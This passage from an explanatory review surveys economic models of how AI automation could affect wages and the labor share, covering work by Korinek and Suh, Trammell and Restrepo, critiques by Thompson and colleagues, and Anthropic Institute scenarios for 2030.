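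In Korinek and Suh's calibration, ε is 0.5 and capital eventually grows by 18 percent a year. As long as people automate less than 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year, faster automation means faster wage growth. If they automate 1 percent a year, wages grow by 2 percent. Between 9 and 18 percent, capital accumulation can't fully keep up, so faster automation slows wage growth. At 15 percent, wages grow by 6 percent a year, much more slowly than output. Above 18 percent, capital permanently grows too slowly to keep up with automation, and wages stagnate at the return on capital even though some tasks still need people.

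Korinek and Suh also simulated specific paths, starting from an economy in which machines do 61 percent of tasks and workers receive 66 percent of income.

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| 1 percent of remaining tasks automated each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2 percent a year |
| All tasks automated within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
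| All tasks automated within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation, with many hard tasks left over | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 as capital catches up |

Under their parameters, the wage starts at about 1.4 and is 0.5 after the collapse, a fall of nearly two-thirds. Output meanwhile grows by 18 percent a year in the 20-year scenario.

A fixed factor makes the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh give a fixed factor 10 percent of income in the slow scenario, wages peak after about 10 years and fall to the return on capital after about 25. The fixed factor lowers the return on new capital until people stop accumulating it, so even slow automation eventually outpaces capital accumulation. Automated research improves the outlook, because if machines speed up technical progress in general, people become more productive along with machines, and wages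 can grow again after the collapse.

The supply of capital could also determine whether the same amount of automation raises or lowers wages in the next few years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, models several scenarios for the US economy up to 2030, which are not forecasts. In the most extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent. If the supply of capital grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in its rental price, which is the paper's main assumption, the average wage ends up 9.7 percent higher than it would be without AI. If the supply grows by only 1 percent, the average wage is 9.2 percent lower. With unlimited capital at an unchanged price, it is 30 percent higher.

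The average also combines very different effects across occupations. Under the main assumption, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other occupations, which AI does not affect directly, are 34 percent higher.

### Why past data can't settle the wage

Trammell and Korinek accept that wages would probably rise at first and might later fall, but they reject the low final wage in Korinek and Suh's calibration as a prediction. They argue that models can fit all the historical data equally well and still imply completely different wages after full automation.

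To see why, write output as

Y = [(AK)^ρ + a₁(a₂BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where a₁ is the weight of labor in production and a₂ adjusts its productivity. If ρ = −1 today, the labor term is a₁/(a₂BL). Setting a₁ and a₂ both to 1 gives exactly the same output as setting both to 10, whatever the amounts of capital and labor, so no observation of today's economy could distinguish the two. But if full automation raises ρ to 1, the labor term becomes a₁a₂BL. The wage is then B in one case and 100 times B in the other.

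Korinek and Suh get a definite answer because they assume that a worker and a unit of capital are equally productive in every task that machines can do. The worked example shows how a wage can collapse, but its final value of 1 likewise depends on an assumption, the choice of units. To predict the actual wage, economists would need to know how much a person adds to output when machines can do everything, and no such economy has existed.

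### Why theory alone leaves the direction open

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argues that wages would not necessarily fall if robots could do all work. Many people find it obvious that they would, since nobody would pay a decent wage for work that a robot can do for the price of a little electricity. That reasoning works for a single occupation, because when robots take it over, its output becomes cheap relative to everything else and the wage there falls. But if robots can do all work, a kilowatt-hour of electricity can produce a lot of valuable goods, so the price of electricity rises and robots are no longer so cheap compared with workers.

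Wages fall across the economy only if something else makes each worker less productive as robots multiply. Trammell considers the case where capital becomes very plentiful and labor's own productivity stays fixed. The result depends on returns to scale, meaning whether doubling both capital and labor would double output.

| If capital and labor both double | Gross but imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
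|---|---|---|
| Output less than doubles | Wages may rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Output doubles | Wages rise | Wages may end up higher or lower, then stay there |
| Output more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Output might fall short of doubling because natural resources are limited, or more than double because a larger economy allows more specialization. Trammell thinks both effects are weak at present. Natural resources account for only a small share of income, and similar countries don't become much richer when they open their borders to trade, as they would if specialization mattered a great deal. The middle row, where output doubles, is therefore a reasonable approximation, and in that case wages rise if people and machines differ even slightly.

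However, Trammell thinks economists often make the opposite mistake and treat the middle row as a guarantee. That row assumes capital has only one use. If robots draw equipment away from workers, wages can fall even when doubling all inputs doubles output and people still complement machines a little. In a discussion below the post, Trammell calls this a possible reason to be more pessimistic about wages than people who worry only about limited resources.

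Automation could also affect different workers' pay differently. In one of Trammell's examples, one type of worker complements machines while another competes with them directly and cannot retrain. Automation then raises pay for the first type and may lower it for the second, which could include almost everyone. Even if wages stay high, Trammell expects that most people's income will eventually come from investments or redistribution, because wages would be a small part of total income.

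## Restrepo: wages tied to the cost of compute

Trammell and Korinek left open how much a person would add to output under full automation. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, offers a way to measure this in terms of compute. Once AI can do all work, a worker is worth at most the compute an AI system would need to do the same work.

The model has only two inputs, human labor and compute. (For physical work, compute stands for a bundle that includes energy.) A worker does one unit of work in a given time, and AI can do the same unit with c units of compute, where c differs between kinds of work. Restrepo writes α for this cost. The total amount of any kind of work is

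X = L + Q/c,

where L is the labor and Q the compute that go into it. All kinds of work combine into output with constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of work doubles output.

Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives and that total compute, although finite at any moment, grows without limit. In this model, the arrival of AGI means that c settles at a finite value for every kind of valuable work. AGI then provides recipes for turning compute into each kind of work, though some may be too expensive to use.

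### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only if the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, does too. Producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science are likely examples. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while the amount of that work and the value of one more unit both stay below some ceiling. Restrepo suggests that crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics may be supplementary.

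This definition is broader than the usual idea of a bottleneck. In the formula Aghion and colleagues use to combine tasks, every task is a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense as long as ρ is below 1. If tasks are gross substitutes, output can grow forever with one task held fixed, but the value of another unit of that task also grows forever, in proportion to (Y/X)^(1−ρ).

AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. With AGI, output can grow as fast as compute, since the economy could spread its compute evenly over all kinds of work. If this growth requires more and more of some bottleneck work, people can't supply it all, because their number is fixed. If the amount of that work stays fixed, the value of one more unit keeps rising while the cost of doing it with compute does not, so using compute eventually becomes worthwhile. The value of supplementary work has a ceiling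 and may never rise enough to justify using compute. People may then do all of that work, because compute is more useful elsewhere.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, presents this as a prediction about most jobs. Restrepo more cautiously calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated.

### Deriving the wage

Suppose that all work is a bottleneck, so that AI does some of every kind. A worker who does a unit of work frees the c units of compute that AI would have needed for it. Having one more worker is therefore just like having c more units of compute, and output becomes a simple sum:

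Y = A(Q + C),

where Q is now total compute, C is the compute it would take to replace all workers, and A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. Workers do whichever work they are capable of that would need the most compute, since this saves the most. Their wage is

W = A × c,

with c taken from that work. People who do only supplementary work that AI leaves alone earn less than this. If they cost more, firms would use AI instead.

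For example, suppose 100 workers can all do both office work and repairs, and output is the square root of the product of the two amounts of work. AI needs 1 unit of compute for a unit of office work and 4 for a unit of repairs. When AI can do both, output is highest when half of Q + C goes to each, so A is 1/4.

| What AI can do | Compute | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
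| Office work only | 3,600 | 600 | 3 | 50% |
| Office work and repairs | 3,600 | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
| Office work and repairs | 39,600 | 10,000 | 1 | 1% |

In the last two rows, every worker does repairs and saves 4 units of compute, so the wage is 4 × 1/4 = 1. Output then grows tenfold, but the wage stays the same.

### Comparative advantage

A common argument is that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. In the version in *What will remain for people to do*, it is more efficient to leave people the tasks in which they have a comparative advantage, even if machines are better at every task.

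Restrepo's model supports only part of this argument. People keep a positive wage because compute is scarce and has other uses. In the example, they specialize completely in repairs. But a growing economy needs more repairs than 100 workers can supply, so AI does repairs as well, and the cost of compute sets the price of repairs. Specialization therefore gives people the best wage available but doesn't make that wage grow. Restrepo compares this to trade between a small country and a very large one, where the large country makes both goods and its costs determine what the small country can charge.

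General technical progress could still make it grow. Restrepo extends the model to let AI do research, which raises the productivity of all work. Output then grows at

g_Q(1 + 1/θ),

where g_Q is the growth rate of compute and θ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The same equations imply that wages grow at g_Q/θ. If compute grows by 30 percent a year and θ is 3, wages grow by 10 percent a year and output by 40 percent. Wages rise quickly in this case, but the labor share still tends to zero.

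### How far the labor share could fall

Once AI does all bottleneck work, labor's share of income can't exceed C/(Q + C), where C is the computing power equivalent to all human labor and Q is the computing power of the world's computers. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. At the lower figure, ten billion people would perform 10^26 operations a second. If computers could perform 10^28, workers would receive at most about 1 percent of income. At the higher figure, computers would have to perform 10^30 operations a second for the limit to be 1 percent.

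Restrepo puts current computing capacity at 10^21, based on a 2023 estimate, and cites 10^54 as a possible long-run level. At 10^21 the formula allows a labor share of almost 100 percent, so it doesn't yet meaningfully limit labor's income. Capacity would have to grow ten-million-fold to reach 10^28. On Restrepo's figures, it grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023, and at that pace it would get there around 2060. The calculation assumes that AI needs as much compute as a brain to replace a worker. If it needed a hundredth as much, the labor share would fall to 1 percent at 10^26 instead of 10^28.

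In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute will keep growing so steadily. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. If neither chips nor algorithms became more efficient, twice as much compute would cost twice as much, and many kinds of automation might never be worth the expense. These figures are old and describe general-purpose processors, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. Still, Restrepo's model assumes unlimited compute. If compute is limited, total income could be smaller and labor's share of it larger.

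### Could total wages fall?

Restrepo proves that total wages with AGI are at least as high as they were before it. Suppose a representative 1 percent of workers move to a zone without AI and work as everyone did before. With constant returns to scale, they produce 1 percent of the old economy's output, all of which went to wages because labor was the only input. The rest of the economy loses what these workers were adding to output, which in a competitive market equals their current wages. A competitive market already maximizes output, so the move can't raise the total. The workers' current wages must therefore be at least as high as what they could produce in the zone.

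The proof covers total wages, so particular groups can still lose. It fails if production needs another scarce input such as land, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if it did not, the combined income from wages and such inputs would still rise. That helps workers only if they own some of those inputs.

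Thompson and colleagues question the assumption of constant returns more broadly. Rare earth minerals could limit growth however much compute and labor are available. Output in Restrepo's model also measures what consumers value, and people change what they buy as they become richer. They may have enough of some goods, or want others mainly because few people can have them, so doubling the quantity of everything might not double its value.

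Thompson and colleagues' objection to the starting point seems more serious. The proof compares AGI with an economy that has no automation, and they say it is unclear whether workers would gain relative to today's partly automated economy. The example shows how workers could lose. When AI can do only office work, repairs are scarce and the wage is 3. Once AI can also do repairs, the wage falls to 1. That is still twice the wage without any AI, so the proof holds, but it is two-thirds less than workers earned when AI could do only office work.

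### Work that customers want a person to do

People might refuse to let machines do some work even when machines could do it. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. They find that enough of these jobs could keep labor scarce and wages growing after full automation becomes possible.

Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. Restrepo suggests that few people would insist on a human therapist if an AI system matched the world's best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and was always available, and that parents would be unlikely to refuse a sick child much better medical care just because no human provided it. In the model, a preference for people means a high c, which raises the limit on the wage but doesn't remove it.

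Thompson and colleagues respond with the example of athletes. Spectators pay partly for human struggle and achievement, so it is hard to see how any amount of compute could replace athletes. If c, the compute needed to replace them, is infinite, the limit on their wage disappears. But Thompson and colleagues add that output could keep growing without AI athletes, as long as the value of an extra athlete stays bounded.

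The outcome depends on how much people spend on services that need only human labor as they become richer. If they always spent 10 percent of their income on them, workers would always receive at least 10 percent of all income, and their total pay would grow with output. If this spending stopped growing, the labor share would still tend to zero. In *What will be scarce?*, aleximas expects the share of income spent on these services to rise, because once people have enough basic goods, they care more about relationships, status and exclusivity.

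Spending has shifted toward health care, education and entertainment as incomes have grown. Machines could not provide most of these services, so the shift doesn't show that customers would pay extra for a person if machines could provide the same service. Sport and live performance are better evidence of that preference, though they employ few people today.

### Gradual and sudden transitions

Wages on the way to AGI depend on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If compute is the limit, the necessary algorithms exist before firms have enough compute to make using them worthwhile. In the example, AI first takes over office work while the wage stays at 0.5. Once compute passes 100 units, all workers do repairs, and the wage rises smoothly as compute grows. It reaches 1 at 400 units, when using AI for repairs becomes worthwhile, and then stays there. With more kinds of work, a group's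 wage can fall for a while as AI takes over one of its tasks, but total wages rise throughout.

If algorithms are what limits automation, compute is plentiful and firms use each new algorithm as soon as it is available. If compute has reached 3,600 units when AI becomes able to do repairs, the wage immediately drops from 3 to 1. At 39,600 units, it would drop from about 10 to 1. Restrepo shows that in this kind of transition, a group's wage always falls suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last of the group's tasks. The workers who gained the most while their skills were scarce can therefore lose the most.

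Restrepo thinks the actual path could combine both patterns. Lichtenberg thinks the present looks more like the sudden pattern and points to construction workers on data centers, who earn about 32 percent more than those on other projects. This premium fits the model, but an ordinary building boom could also produce it.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues study a much shorter period in their September 2026 paper. In their model, AI takes over only part of cognitive work, and compute is not separate from other capital, so wages don't depend directly on the cost of compute.

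This paper and Restrepo's both have ties to Anthropic. Restrepo has been on the company's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. The Anthropic Institute published the scenarios, and NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) identifies Anton Korinek as Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies. Korinek and colleagues write that their views are not necessarily the company's.

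Their model divides workers into two groups. About 62 percent work in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which AI affects directly. The rest have jobs such as construction or electrical work. Tasks are gross complements, with ε = 0.5. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs must search for new ones, mostly in the other group, where they are at a disadvantage. Wages in cognitive occupations also adjust slowly, so weaker demand leads partly to layoffs.

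The scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it saves, how often it replaces workers instead of assisting them, and how many new tasks it creates. Wages in the table are relative to an economy without AI.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of AI use that replaces workers | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
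| New human tasks per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

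In the extreme scenario the average wage rises, but fewer people have jobs, so total labor income is only 0.5 percent higher than it would be without AI. Capital income is 81 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' lost income and still leave everyone else better off.

The split between lower pay and unemployment depends on how fast cognitive wages adjust, and economists have no agreed estimate of that speed. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted immediately, they would be 42 percent lower than without AI, and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, they would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, with 24 percent of cognitive workers unemployed.

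Some omissions probably make the results too optimistic for workers. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model ignores consumer demand. People who lose their jobs spend less, which could lead to further job losses. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could reduce the large wage gains outside cognitive work. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some outside economists doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, and others thought the modest scenario understated what data already show.

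Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's abilities and use, and the typical answers implied an economy close to the substantial scenario. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how rapidly AI improves and spreads. But the three scenarios hardly differ before 2028, so GDP and employment figures may not distinguish between them until then.
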